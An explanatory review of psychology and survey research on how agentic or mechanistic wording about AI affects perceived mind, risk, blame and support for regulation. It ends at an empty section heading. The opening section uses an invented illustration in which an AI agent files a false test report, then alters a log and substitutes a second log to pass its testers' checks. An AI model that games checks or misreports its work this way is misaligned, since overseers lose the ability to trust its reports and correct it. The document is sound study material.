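# Audience research on agentic and mechanistic descriptions of AI risk

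## What are agentic and mechanistic descriptions of AI risk?

An agentic description of an AI system presents the system as acting, and may give it goals, knowledge or intentions. A mechanistic description explains the same behaviour by the system's training, design, inputs and outputs, or by the actions of the people who built and used it. Psychologists, linguists and survey researchers test whether the choice of description changes how dangerous people think AI is, whom they blame when it fails, how much they trust it and whether they want governments to regulate it. The choice is hardest to avoid in warnings about loss of control, when people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. Such warnings are difficult to write without making the AI the subject of a verb.

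In an invented example, a company tests an AI agent, a language-model program that carries out long tasks with little supervision. The testers ask it to copy a database, check the copy and file a report. The check fails, but the report lists it as passed. The testers then add a script that compares the report with the system log. On the next run, the log contains an altered line, and the false report passes the comparison. The testers lock the log. On the third run, there is a second log, the script reads that one instead, and the false report passes again.

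An agentic account of the test might read:

> The agent knew the copy was bad and lied about it. Each time the testers tried to catch it, it found another way to hide what it had done, because it wanted to pass.

And a mechanistic one:

> Training had rewarded reports that scored well with graders. During a test, the system produced a report with an incorrect status for the database check.

The mechanistic account looks more careful because it contains no claims about knowledge or motive, and it identifies a cause that an engineer could change. But it leaves out the second and third runs. Someone who read only this version could reasonably expect one extra check to fix the problem, although it did not do so in the test.

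The missing fact, that different actions can serve the same end, is an old one in psychology. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James compared Romeo with iron filings drawn to a magnet. The filings press against a card placed in their way, but Romeo climbs a wall to get past it. For the lover, James wrote, "it is the end which is fixed, the path may be modified indefinitely". The philosophical essay *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* turns this into something like a test for when describing behaviour in terms of goals is useful. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different sensory inputs, and no single chemical explanation covers just those behaviours, but "it wants food" does. By that standard, the agentic account of the database test has some support, because a false report, an altered line and a substitute log are three different operations with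 the same result.

Still, nothing in mechanistic language forces the omission:

> Training had rewarded reports that scored well with graders. The system first passed the testers' check with a false report. The testers tightened the check twice, and each time the system's output changed in a way that passed, first with an altered log and then with a substitute log.

This version keeps the adaptation without using "knew", "lied" or "wanted", but it is longer, which matters in a headline. An agentic account can leave out the adaptation just as easily, since "the agent lied" describes only the first run.

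### Facts, grammar and mental vocabulary

An agentic description and a mechanistic one can differ in several ways at once, and studies often vary these differences together under one name, such as "anthropomorphic framing".

Descriptions of AI risk can differ in facts, grammar and mental vocabulary. "The agent filed a false report and then altered the log" includes an action that is missing from "the agent filed a false report". Differences in grammar concern who or what is the subject of the verb, as in "the agent filed a false report", "a false report appeared" and "the company released a system that files false reports". Mental vocabulary consists of words such as *wants*, *knows* and *lies* that credit the system with a mind. A description can have agentic grammar without mental vocabulary, as in "the agent filed a report that contradicted the log".

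A content manipulation changes the facts readers are given. If readers of the longer story about the log feel more threatened, it may be because they learned something alarming. A wording manipulation changes the language but keeps the facts the same, and only this kind of experiment can show that the description itself caused the effect. Most experiments that describe an AI as autonomous, meaning that it acts without outside direction and sets its own goals, are content manipulations. Experiments on metaphor and phrasing are intended as wording manipulations.

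In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025), Petersen and Almor set out to vary grammar, but their two stories also differ in their use of mental verbs. They modeled the stories on a pair of sentences from earlier research on accidents, in which either a woman "toppled the candle" or "the candle toppled". Those sentences differ only in grammar. Petersen and Almor's stories are about a medical chatbot that recommends a dangerous home cure. In the agentic story, the chatbot "tried" to give accurate advice based on what it "knew" about users. In the other, the company designed the chatbot to give accurate advice based on the company's data about users. A difference between the two groups of readers could therefore come from either the grammatical subject or the mental verbs.

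Careful editing can't remove the factual claims that mental vocabulary partly makes. "Lied" implies that the system had the information that the check had failed and that its report contradicted this, and testers can look for evidence of both in the logs. A reader who takes "lied" to be worse news than "produced an incorrect status" may therefore be drawing a sensible inference from the word. Because even a well-made wording manipulation can imply facts in this way, a good study includes a question about what readers took the text to say.

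### Describing a system as humanlike and designing it to seem so

Anthropomorphism, the ascription of human characteristics to something that is not human, can come from a writer's words or from the product itself. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, call the first "anthropomorphization by description" and the second anthropomorphization by design. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, list features that a maker can build in, including names, voices, faces, emotional language and a chatbot's use of "I".

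Humanlike descriptions of AI and humanlike design call for different remedies. Editors control how their publications describe a chatbot, and the company that makes it controls how it talks to users. Inie and colleagues found earlier experiments on humanlike robots, voice assistants and websites, but none on humanlike descriptions of AI products. The results of those experiments are only weak evidence of how people respond to descriptions, such as those in a press release.

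Inie and colleagues sort humanlike descriptions into four kinds. Some present the machine as a cognizer that knows, believes or decides. Others present it as an agent that collects, monitors or chooses. Biological metaphors give it neurons and synapses, and verbs of communication have users *ask* it things and have it *tell* them things. The paper acknowledges that these kinds overlap, since a computer that "decides" is both an agent and a cognizer. Humanlike wording isn't always agentic. For example, "neural network" borrows from the human body without describing the software as doing anything. Verbs of communication are the hardest to avoid. Freire and colleagues point out that in "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France", the verb alone gives ChatGPT the role of a speaker. They doubt that this kind of grammar is a proper cause of anthropomorphism, and suggest that it strengthens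 a tendency people already have.

### What people ascribe when they ascribe a mind

Describing an AI in humanlike terms may not make readers see it as humanlike. To check whether it does, researchers measure mind perception, the judgement that something has mental capacities, by asking people to rate those capacities. Most of this work goes back to *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, a one-page article in *Science* in which Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) asked whether people see minds on a single scale, from less mind to more, or on several.

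They ran an online survey with 13 characters: seven living human forms, from a fetus to the respondent, plus a frog, a dog, a chimpanzee, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot named Kismet. Each respondent chose one mental capacity, such as the capacity to feel pain, and compared all 78 possible pairs of characters, using a five-point scale to show which they judged to have more of it. There were 18 capacities, and six further surveys asked for personal judgements, such as which character the respondent liked more. The team analysed 2,399 completed surveys from 2,040 people.

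They then averaged the ratings for each character and found two groups of capacities whose ratings rose and fell together. The first, which they named Experience, contained 11 capacities, including hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, consciousness and joy. The seven capacities in the second, Agency, were self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought. God scored high on Agency and low on Experience. Kismet scored low on Experience and somewhat higher on Agency, though far below an adult human on both.

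Agency and Experience were associated with different moral judgements. When respondents compared two characters, they tended to say that the one with more Agency would deserve more punishment for causing a death (a correlation of 0.82, against 0.22 for Experience) and that the one with more Experience would be more painful to harm (0.85, against 0.26 for Agency). The 2007 study matters for AI risk mainly because of the link between Agency and punishment. If an agentic description raises perceived agency, it ought to affect blame, and it could do so even if no one believes that the system feels anything.

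The study has limits as evidence about AI. Its correlations are across 13 characters, only one of which was a machine, and they show only association. Gray and colleagues also described that machine, Kismet, in agentic terms. They told respondents that it "perceives" social signals and delivers "his own signals" back to people, so its score reflects the wording as well as the robot. Kismet communicated through gaze, posture and babble. Memory, communication and emotion recognition are all part of the Agency dimension, and a chatbot that converses fluently displays them much more convincingly than Kismet could, so the robot's 2007 position is a poor guide to where people would place AI systems now.

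Researchers also disagree about the dimensions. Weisman and colleagues, whose abstract Bownds (2017) reproduces, called the two-part conclusion premature. They argued that Experience and Agency may describe how people tell dogs, robots and God apart, but not how they divide up mental life. From four large studies, they concluded that people divide it into body, heart and mind. This matters less for the experiments on AI than it might seem, since most of them examine how people see one kind of being. But it is a reason to check which capacities a questionnaire covers and to be wary of a single "mind" score.

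### Why people reach for minds

One reason to describe a machine as having goals is that doing so helps predict its behavior. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) considers a person trying to predict a chess computer's next move. She could work from its physical state, tracing electrical energy through the circuits, but this would take far too long. She could work from its design, following the program step by step, but the best chess programs had already become too complex for even their designers to do this. Or she could assume that the machine has certain information and the goal of winning, and work out the most rational move. Dennett calls this method the intentional stance. Anyone who applies it to the database test, and treats the agent as trying to pass, would expect trouble on the third run.

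The method assumes that the system is well designed for its goal, so it fails where the design is poor. A system may give a false report because of a simple error, and a tester who is already looking for a motive may find one anyway.

In 1971, Dennett held that taking the intentional stance towards a machine does not commit anyone to the view that it has beliefs. He treated the choice as pragmatic, one a player can drop at will, and Freire and colleagues summarise him that way. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, went further and held that any system whose behaviour the stance reliably predicts is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". "The agent wanted to pass" is a convenient shorthand on the earlier view but could be literally true on the later one. Rating scales that ask how far an AI "has intentions" rarely show which of these views audiences have in mind.

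*On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) proposes three factors that influence whether people attribute human traits to nonhuman things. The first is how readily knowledge about humans comes to mind and seems to fit, as it does when a thing looks or talks like a person. The second, effectance motivation, is the wish to understand and predict one's surroundings. The third is the desire for company, which makes lonely people more inclined to see human traits in pets and gadgets.

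The second factor bears most directly on reports of AI failures. *Making Sense by Making Sentient* (Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, 2010) tested it. In a survey of 49 students, those whose computers malfunctioned more often were more likely to say that the computer seemed to have a mind of its own (a correlation of 0.52). In an experiment, 32 people rated 30 gadgets on a seven-point scale of humanlike mental qualities. Half the gadgets had descriptions that made them seem unpredictable. One was an alarm clock that either runs away or jumps on its owner when the owner presses snooze; in the predictable version, the owner programs which it does. The unpredictable gadgets averaged 2.02 and the predictable ones 1.69. The difference is reliable, but both averages are near the bottom of the scale, so people attributed little mind to either kind of gadget.

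If this carries over to AI, readers will tend to see a mind in any account of a system doing something its makers did not expect, and a mechanistic rewrite can reduce this tendency but not remove it. Petersen and Almor also predict from the same theories that people who know AI well should rely less on the model of it that a sentence implies, because they already have their own. That would matter a good deal for expert officials.

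### From a description to a view on regulation

The claim that agentic language makes people want more regulation of AI depends on three steps. First, the language leads readers to attribute more mind to the system. Second, attributing more mind to it changes how much risk they perceive, whom they blame or how much they trust it. Third, those changes affect their support for regulation. Few experiments have to establish all three steps, and evidence for one step is not evidence for the others.

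Effects also shrink as they pass along a chain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agentic description raises the degree to which readers attribute a mind to a system by 0.3 standard deviations, and that each of the two later links passes on 0.3 of the effect. Support for regulation would then move by 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.027 standard deviations, which is too small for an ordinary survey experiment to detect. The description may also affect support more directly, since the altered log is alarming whether or not the reader attributes a mind to the system. The middle links can also have opposing effects, because the same reader may see a system that plans well as both more dangerous and more competent.

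The causation could also run the other way. *Two motivations for two dimensions of mind* (2014) observes that people monitor and anticipate their enemies' actions, and that the wish to predict others is a major reason for attributing minds to them. Someone who already finds AI threatening may therefore attribute intentions to it. A survey that finds a correlation between fear and perceived mind cannot show which causes the other, but an experiment that randomly assigns descriptions can at least establish the first step in the chain, the effect of the description.

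These experiments often report Cohen's d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread around their average. By convention, a d of about 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Published values are worth checking when the same people rated both versions. Waytz and colleagues report a d of 1.03 for their gadgets, but the averages and standard deviations they publish give a difference of only about a third of a standard deviation.

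A Bayes factor measures how many times more likely the data are under one hypothesis than under another. A factor of 10 in favour of "no effect" means the results were ten times as likely if the wording did nothing as if it had the effect the researchers specified. A non-significant result cannot show that the data favour "no effect".

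## Do people who see a mind in AI also see more danger in it?

In the survey that comes closest to addressing this question, Americans who saw more of a mind in language models tended to feel less threatened by AI. They also cared more about how people treat it. The Sentience Institute, a research organisation that studies digital minds, ran the survey in 2023 as a supplement to its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience survey (AIMS). The researchers measured these attitudes and did not try to change them, so the result doesn't show that seeing a mind in AI makes people feel less threatened. It is still some evidence against the assumption that people fear AI because they think it has a mind.

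### The AIMS survey

AIMS has published three main waves, from 2021, 2023 and late 2024. The supplement ran once, from May to July 2023, and focused on AI safety and language models. In *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023) surveyed 1,099 US adults and weighted the answers to match the census on age, gender, region, ethnicity, education and income.

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports how strongly respondents agreed with statements about danger from AI, on a scale from 1 to 7 with 4 as the midpoint. "AI is likely to cause human extinction" averaged 3.86, slightly on the side of disagreement. Harm to the respondent personally averaged 4.39, harm to people in the USA 4.94 and harm to future generations 5.07. The harm averages are a weak sign of alarm, because it is easy to agree that AI "may be harmful".

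*Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports the newest published wave, from November and December 2024. Of 1,099 US adults, 17% believed that sentient robots or AIs already exist, 45% did not and 38% were unsure. Among those with an opinion, 66% supported a ban on developing sentient AI, up from 58% in 2021 and 62% in 2023. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) mentions a further wave and a supplement in 2025 but gives no results. *AI Topline* (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2026) has more recent figures on danger. In its October 2025 survey of 2,519 US adults, 48.6% rated AI as very or extremely risky for society, and 34.7% rated it that risky for the average American.

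The 2024 wave also included 1,510 people from Prolific, an online platform for recruiting paid research participants. Much of the research on perceived minds in AI uses Prolific. Its participants saw less mind in AI than the nationally representative sample and felt less threatened by it, and only 57% of them backed the ban. They were also more likely to have had a conversation with an AI (64% versus 29%). Differences in demographics and experience with AI did not reliably explain the gaps in attitudes, so researchers can't simply reweight a Prolific sample to make it represent the country.

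### What counts as a mind

In the 2023 supplement, respondents rated how far current language models, "like ChatGPT", have each of 14 capacities. The team averaged the ratings into one index of perceived mind. They also ran a factor analysis, which looks for items whose ratings rise and fall together, and found three groups:

- **Cognitive-relational:** mainly being rational, thinking analytically, being friendly with humans, understanding and upholding human values, and maintaining human-safe goals.
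- **Self-direction:** mainly seeking power, having their own motivations and deciding their own goals.
- **Affective-experiential:** having feelings and experiencing emotions.

Gray and colleagues' Agency dimension has roughly come apart here. Respondents grouped analytical thinking with friendliness, and put power-seeking somewhere else.

In the main result, higher scores on the whole index went with less perceived threat and less "caution", which the team measured as support for global bans on sentient AI, AI-enhanced humans and robot-human hybrids. They also went with more trust in AI, more positive emotions towards it and more concern for its treatment. But three of the 14 capacities in the index are friendliness, upholding human values and maintaining human-safe goals. Someone who rates a language model highly on those has more or less said that it is safe, and would be unlikely to then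 report feeling threatened. Part of the negative correlation therefore probably comes from including these three items in the index.

Warnings about loss of control concern a different sort of mind, one that seeks power and sets its own goals. Only a few of the index's 14 items measure these traits, so the average could easily hide a positive link between self-direction and fear. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that future research examine how self-direction relates to perceived threat. For now, the supplement is decent evidence that people who think well of AI's mind fear AI less, though it is weak evidence about how people respond if they think AI sets its own goals.

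In the main waves, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2023) made 93 comparisons between 2021 and 2023, before and after the release of ChatGPT, and found statistically significant changes in only nine. But perceived mind and perceived threat both rose, according to the team's summary of the surveys in a forum post also called *Public Opinion on AI Safety*. The two Prolific gaps also run in the same direction, with less perceived mind and less perceived threat. Mind and threat therefore move together across years and across samples, but within the 2023 supplement, people who saw more mind in AI tended to see less threat.

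These findings are compatible. The arrival of ChatGPT could have led the country as a whole to see AI as both more mindlike and more dangerous, while at any given moment AI enthusiasts saw more mind and less danger in it than critics did. But because the same survey programme contains both positive and negative correlations, people can pick whichever one supports their theory.

### Three explanations for one correlation

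The supplement's correlation between seeing a mind in AI and seeing danger in it is negative, though people usually discuss the link as if it were positive. A positive link would have three obvious explanations: seeing a mind in AI could make people afraid of it, fear could make them see a mind, or exposure to AI news could produce both. Each explanation needs a different form to account for a negative correlation.

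Perceiving a mind in AI may reduce fear, because a person who believes that a chatbot understands human values may expect it to respect them. Fear may instead reduce perceived mind, because people who feel threatened by AI may be unwilling to credit it with anything admirable. Pauketat and colleagues raise both possibilities and do not choose between them. The second seems to conflict with the idea that people ascribe minds to their enemies, but the two could be about different capacities. A frightened person might deny that an AI has feelings or good judgement but readily believe that it schemes.

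The third explanation is that exposure to AI raises perceived mind and lowers fear. The 2024 data give it some support. The team estimated how much each difference between the Prolific and representative samples contributed to their gaps in attitude. Prolific's participants had more exposure to AI, and the estimates imply that this raised their perceived mind and lowered their perceived threat. However, the estimates for a separate measure of particular experiences, such as talking to an AI or reading a book about AI ethics, pointed toward higher perceived threat. The survey's main question about media exposure covers films, comics, news, product descriptions and conference papers together, so someone who follows product launches and someone who reads articles about extinction can give the same answer.

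Exposure alone is probably too weak to explain the correlation between perceived mind and perceived risk. If it were the only thing connecting them, their correlation would equal the product of their correlations with exposure. In the 2023 data, exposure correlated at −0.11 with perceived risk. If it correlated with perceived mind as strongly as it did with trust in AI, at 0.49, the product would be 0.49 × −0.11, or only about −0.05. A general liking for AI looks like a better candidate for the common cause, since trust in AI correlated at −0.43 with perceived risk.

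A common cause of that kind could even hide an effect in the opposite direction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each standard deviation of perceived mind raises fear by 0.1 standard deviations, while each standard deviation of liking for AI lowers it by 0.5. If perceived mind and liking correlate at 0.5, perceived mind and fear will correlate at 0.1 − (0.5 × 0.5), or −0.15. A survey would then find that people who see more mind in AI are less afraid, even though seeing a mind makes them more afraid. Surveying more people would only make the estimate of this misleading correlation more precise. Researchers can avoid the problem with experiments in which they randomly assign who hears that an AI acts on its own.

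### Perceived risk, trust and support for regulation

People who see AI as risky are much more likely to want restrictions on it, whatever makes them see it that way. Bullock and colleagues used the 2023 supplement to predict support for slowing AI development and for bans. They measured support for slowing with three statements about public campaigns and government regulation that slow development. For bans, they used statements about banning artificial general intelligence smarter than humans, data centres large enough to train such systems, and the development of sentient AI.

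Support for slowing and support for bans correlated at 0.64, so the team used seemingly unrelated regressions, which estimate an equation for each outcome and let the errors of the two equations correlate. They began with demographics and exposure to AI, then added three kinds of trust, then perceived risk, which averaged the extinction and harm statements. Each coefficient below is the change in support, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation rise in the predictor, holding the other predictors constant.

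| Predictor | Slowing, before adding risk | Banning, before adding risk | Slowing, with risk | Banning, with risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in government | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.11 | −0.14 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust in AI technologies | −0.37 | −0.39 | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Perceived risk | – | – | 0.49 | 0.59 |

Demographics and exposure accounted for 8% of the variation in support for slowing AI and 6% for bans. Adding trust raised these figures to 28% and 20%, and adding perceived risk raised both to 46%. Perceived risk was the strongest predictor of support for either policy, and was somewhat stronger for bans. Among people who saw equal risk, those who trusted AI companies supported slowing AI less. For bans, that link disappeared once the model included perceived risk. Bullock and colleagues infer that trust in companies may affect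 support for bans mainly by influencing perceived risk.

Two of the three questions in the government index ask whether governments have the power to regulate AI and enforce the rules, so they measure belief that regulation can work more than trust in government. When the team used only the question that mentions trust, the coefficients in the full model fell to 0.08 for both policies. Before any adjustment, people who trusted governments more were less supportive of slowing AI (a correlation of −0.28) and of bans (−0.20). This is because people who trust governments on AI also tend to trust companies and the technology. The positive coefficient appears only when the model compares people with similar levels of those other kinds of trust.

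None of these models included perceived mind as a predictor. Bullock and colleagues use "digital minds", a phrase in their title, to mean generative AI systems such as language models. The same respondents had answered questions about 14 mental capacities in the supplement, but the regressions did not include those answers. Sentience appears only as one of the things respondents could want to ban. So the paper can't show whether people who see a mind in AI want more or less regulation. Its evidence concerns the last step in the chain from a description of AI to a view on regulation.

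Even there, the study has limits, most of which Bullock and colleagues acknowledge. All the answers came from one questionnaire, so a respondent's mood or habit of agreeing could inflate the correlations. The questionnaire focused on risk and safety, which may have influenced people's answers. The team could not test cause and effect. Some of the opinions they correlated also overlap. Thinking that AI is likely to cause human extinction, for example, is hardly separate from favouring a ban on AI smarter than humans.

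### AI researchers and the public

In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 825 US adults and 582 researchers who had published at major AI conferences for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025). They asked whether AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than systems without it. They defined subjective experience as having one's own point of view, from which one perceives things and feels, for instance, pleasure or pain. Among the public, 59% agreed and 14% disagreed, compared with 46% and 25% of the researchers.

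AIMS asked a different question, which may be why its correlation looks like the reverse of this result. It relates people's views of today's language models to their own fears, whereas Dreksler and colleagues asked people to compare two hypothetical machines. The public may also have assumed that the machine with subjective experience was more capable, since most thought an AI would need such experience to work as a therapist or a judge or to write complex books. There was no such task for which most researchers thought this, and they were also less inclined than the public to call the machine with subjective experience more dangerous.

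The median researcher put the chance that any current AI system had subjective experience at 1%, and the median member of the public put it at 5%. The researchers' mean was 12%, so a minority of them gave far higher figures. Their median rose to 25% for 2034 and 70% for 2100, compared with 30% and 60% among the public. Researchers also gave a lower probability that AI would never have subjective experience (a median of 10%, against 25% among the public). After combining all the forecasts, Dreksler and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups' timelines.

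The groups differed more over policy. Two-thirds of the public (66%) wanted governments to immediately regulate AI with subjective experience, while researchers split 41% to 40%. A government ban was opposed by 66% of researchers and 41% of the public, with 31% of the public in favour. Later the same year, AIMS found more than twice as much public support for banning sentient AI. Its percentages exclude people with no opinion and its proposal is worded differently, which may explain some of the gap, but the gap is still a reason not to rely heavily on a single figure for public support.

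As a group, then, AI researchers did not rule out minds in machines. But Dreksler and colleagues asked about experience, and an AI could plan, deceive its testers and resist correction without feeling anything. A researcher who answered 1% might still think that current systems pursue goals and be comfortable with the sentence "the model hid its mistake".

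## Does being told that an AI acts on its own make people feel more threatened?

Being told that an AI acts on its own makes people feel only a little more threatened. In three experiments about an imaginary office assistant, people who read that it acted on its own rated AI as slightly more harmful than people who read that it could not, but they were no more in favor of banning advanced AI. An older experiment, with robots that could supposedly ignore human orders, did find more opposition to research.

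Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, invented an assistant, Corion, to separate autonomy from sentience, which stories about AI usually combine. Sentience is the capacity to sense and feel, and ascribing it to something is close to what this literature calls perceived experience. The team randomly assigned participants to read that Corion had autonomy, sentience, both or neither. A general liking for AI therefore can't explain the differences between groups, although it could in the AIMS survey.

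### The Corion stories

The team first ran three pilot studies with 374 US adults to find out what the two words mean to ordinary people. Participants associated autonomy with independence, freedom, decision-making and control, and sentience with feeling, thinking, awareness and consciousness. Another group, asked to rank specific capacities, linked free will to both concepts. This overlap mattered later because readers who learned that Corion had one capacity tended to assume that it had the other.

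Four experiments followed, with 2,702 people recruited through Prolific. The platform's US users see less mind in AI, and feel less threatened by it, than the US population as a whole. The team published its hypotheses and planned analyses in advance. All participants read that Corion was a new "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations, solves problems, and searches for and summarises information.

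In Experiment 1, half the participants then read seven statements that described Corion as autonomous, such as "can turn themselves on at any time" and "acts completely independently from others in the world". They also read a short example in which a breeze cools the room and Corion switches itself on, abandons its calculations and spends a long time reading about wind and heat. The other half read seven opposing statements, such as "cannot turn themselves on ever", and an example in which Corion stays off after the breeze until someone needs a new calculation.

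Both groups then read the same account of Corion's day at work. The morning goes well, but in the afternoon the boss blames Corion for a mistake and tells it to work overtime, although all its colleagues can stop. Participants rated Corion's mind on sliders from 0 to 100, with items such as "having feelings" and "thinking analytically". They also answered questions about AI in general on scales from 1 to 7. Three items measured perceived harm (for example, "Robots/AIs may be harmful to future generations of people") and three measured support for bans on advanced AI.

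These experiments vary what people are told an AI can do, such as whether an assistant can switch itself on. They therefore test whether information about autonomy worries people, not whether agentic wording does.

### What autonomy and sentience changed

In Experiment 1, which had 254 participants, people who read the autonomy text rated Corion's autonomy at 75 out of 100 on average, compared with 12 among the rest. That gap mostly shows that people had read the text, since it described Corion as having its own goals and the questionnaire asked whether Corion could decide its own goals. The text also had a large effect on perceived mind (d = 1.47), which is a more interesting result. Perceived harm from AI rose by about half a point on the seven-point scale, a small effect (d = 0.28), and support for bans did not reliably change (d = 0.12).

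In Experiment 2, 256 other people read the same story, but with Corion's sentience varied instead of its autonomy. In one version the breeze gives Corion "intense pleasure" and leaves it content for a long time, and in the other it feels nothing. Sentience raised perceived mind more than autonomy had (d = 2.14). It also raised perceived harm (d = 0.32) and support for bans (d = 0.30). On these results alone, sentience seems to alarm people at least as much as autonomy does, and to be more likely to make them want a ban.

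In Experiment 3, 741 participants each read one text about autonomy and one about sentience, so that Corion was described as autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Autonomy again raised perceived harm, but sentience no longer did, and sentience now slightly reduced support for bans. Experiment 4 repeated the design with 1,451 people but removed the labels "autonomy" and "sentience" from the texts, in case they clashed with people's own ideas of what the words mean. Autonomy still raised perceived harm, but by less. Sentience had no detectable effect on perceived harm or support for bans.

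For Experiments 3 and 4, Pauketat and colleagues report partial eta squared, the share of variation in the answers that a factor accounts for once the other factors are set aside. For two groups of equal size, it converts to Cohen's d as follows:

d = 2 × √(η² / (1 − η²))

The effect of autonomy on perceived harm in Experiment 4 had a partial eta squared of 0.003, which converts to a Cohen's d of 2 × √(0.003 / 0.997), or about 0.11. The other results in the table were converted in the same way, using the published test statistics where those are more precise.

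| Effect, as Cohen's d | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 | Experiment 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy on perceived mind | 1.47 | – | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Autonomy on perceived harm | 0.28 | – | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| Autonomy on support for bans | not significant | – | not significant | not significant |
| Sentience on perceived mind | – | 2.14 | 2.49 | 1.97 |
| Sentience on perceived harm | – | 0.32 | not significant | not significant |
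| Sentience on support for bans | – | 0.30 | −0.15 | not significant |

A d of 0.11 is very small. If you picked one person at random from each group in Experiment 4, the one who had read about an autonomous Corion would have the higher harm score about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ. For perceived mind, the figure would be about 69%.

The harm effect shrank from one experiment to the next, but the decline may be due to chance. Small experiments give imprecise estimates, and all three results are compatible with a single true effect. Their average, weighted by sample size, is about a sixth of a standard deviation. This is a safer estimate than the 0.28 from Experiment 1, and it suggests that autonomy makes people see AI as slightly more harmful.

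### Readers fill in what the text leaves out

The sentience results are harder to explain, because sentience raised perceived harm in Experiment 2 but not in Experiments 3 and 4. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that readers in Experiment 2 assumed a sentient Corion was also autonomous. The text didn't mention autonomy, yet describing Corion as sentient raised ratings of its autonomy by 37 points out of 100. In Experiments 3 and 4, the text specified whether Corion was autonomous, so readers had much less to assume.

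The effect sizes in Experiments 1 and 2 are reasonably consistent with the idea that perceived autonomy drives perceived harm. In Experiment 1, perceived autonomy rose by 63 points and perceived harm by 0.48 points. If perceived autonomy were all that mattered, the 37-point rise in Experiment 2 should have added about 0.28 points to perceived harm. The actual increase was 0.53 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.12 to 0.93, which includes the predicted value. Exploratory analyses of Experiment 4 also suggest that the descriptions affected perceived harm through perceived autonomy.

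However, this can't account for the results on bans. Autonomy had no reliable effect on support for bans in any experiment, so assuming that Corion was autonomous shouldn't have made anyone in Experiment 2 more favourable to them. Pauketat and colleagues offer two reasons why the effect might have reversed in Experiment 3: news coverage had changed after the release of ChatGPT, or the explicit labels had confused people. Experiment 4 fits neither explanation. It had no labels, but the positive effect did not return. It also took place after ChatGPT's release, but the negative effect did not persist. Chance is a possible explanation, although the effects in Experiments 2 and 3 differ by about three times the standard error of the difference, which is a lot for chance alone. Averaged across all three experiments, the effect of sentience on support for bans is close to zero, although Experiment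 2 alone would suggest a positive effect and Experiment 3 alone a negative one.

Readers also inferred feelings from autonomy. In Experiment 1, the text about autonomy did not mention feelings, but people who read it rated Corion about 30 points higher on capacities such as feeling pain (d = 1.30). When the text also specified whether Corion was sentient, the effect fell to about 0.25. This probably explains much of why the effect of autonomy on perceived mind fell from 1.47 to about 0.7, because the mind scale includes emotions as well as thinking. Describing an AI as pursuing its own goals may therefore lead readers to believe that it has feelings, but writers can prevent most of this effect by saying whether it does.

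### From a perceived mind to a ban

In the Corion experiments, describing the assistant as autonomous strongly affected how much of a mind people thought it had, weakly affected how much harm they perceived, and had no detectable effect on their support for bans.

Experiment 4 found no effect on support for bans, but it was probably too small to detect one. Perceived harm and support for bans correlated at 0.58. Even if that correlation were entirely causal, an increase of 0.11 standard deviations in perceived harm would raise support for bans by only 0.11 × 0.58, or about 0.06 standard deviations. An experiment would need more than 8,000 participants to have a good chance of detecting that. Experiment 4 had 1,451, enough to rule out an effect much larger than 0.1 in either direction. The result is therefore what one would expect even if perceived harm does influence policy views, because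 perceived harm rose so little.

The bans also didn't fit the story well. One item on the scale concerned the development of sentience in AI, and another proposed a global ban on "AI-enhanced humans". Someone worried by Corion's independence might want a law that requires an off switch, or a limit on what AI agents can do without permission, but see no reason to ban either of those. Pauketat and colleagues checked that the results held without the item on sentience, but the remaining items still weren't about autonomy. The experiments show that autonomy didn't change support for these particular bans, but they are much weaker evidence about support for regulating AI agents.

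Reading about an autonomous AI also made people more sympathetic to AI. In Experiment 1, participants who read about an autonomous Corion agreed more strongly that AIs deserve respectful treatment (d = 0.44) and that considerations of fairness apply to them (d = 0.33). In Experiment 4 these effects were about 0.24 and 0.18, both larger than the effect on perceived harm. A reader who feels a bit more threatened by AI and a bit more protective of it has reasons both to support a ban and to oppose one. It is reasonable to suspect that the two reactions cancel out, but Pauketat and colleagues did not test this.

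### A weak test of fear

The design could have made the effect of autonomy look larger or smaller than it would be in a news report, so it is unclear how much these results apply to warnings about loss of control.

The comparison text probably makes the effect look larger. Mechanistic descriptions of AI normally don't mention autonomy, but this one denies it outright. One group read about a machine that acts "completely independently" and the other about a machine that can't even turn itself on, and few real pairs of descriptions differ that much. The experiments also had no group that read a neutral description, so it's unclear whether any difference arose because the autonomy text worried people or because the denial reassured them. A company that promises its assistant never acts without instructions might get much of the same effect through reassurance.

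The story itself probably makes the effect look smaller. Corion does nothing dangerous; it reads about the weather. Then the boss blames it for a mistake and keeps it late. Every group received this episode, which invites more pity than fear. The ability to turn itself on at any time would be alarming if people were trying to shut Corion down, but nobody in the story is. By comparison, the agent that altered a log to pass a database check was working against the people in charge of it.

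The questions about harm may have weakened the effect further, because they covered robots and AIs in general and participants had read about just one. Someone could decide that Corion was creepy, or would make a terrible employee, without changing their opinion of AI in general. Participants were not asked whether Corion itself was dangerous. That question would have tested more directly whether perceived autonomy leads to perceived threat, and could well have produced a larger effect.

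### Robots that can ignore orders

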